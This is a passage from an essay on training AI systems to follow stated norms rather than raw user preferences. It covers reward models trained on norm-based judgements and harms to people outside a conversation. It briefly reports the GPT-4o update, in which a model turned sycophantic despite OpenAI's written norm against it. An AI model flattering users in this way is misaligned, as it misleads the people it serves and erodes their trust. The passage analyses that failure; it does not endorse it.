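Writing down a norm isn't enough either. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but the norm had too little influence on the signals used in training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

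To train on a norm, a developer needs someone to judge which of two answers follows it better. A reward model can learn from those judgements just as it learns from preferences, so the two approaches have more in common than the debate suggests. The main difference is the question that annotators answer. They decide for themselves what counts when asked "Which answer do you prefer?", but if they are asked "Which answer would a careful financial adviser give?", the score reflects how well an answer meets a stated standard. That score still doesn't measure welfare, but people can argue about whether the standard is a good one.

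Norms have a clearer advantage when an answer affects someone outside the conversation. Users asked for feedback a month later might say they regret how they handled a quarrel, but their feedback wouldn't show how the quarrel harmed the other person, who never rates the advice.
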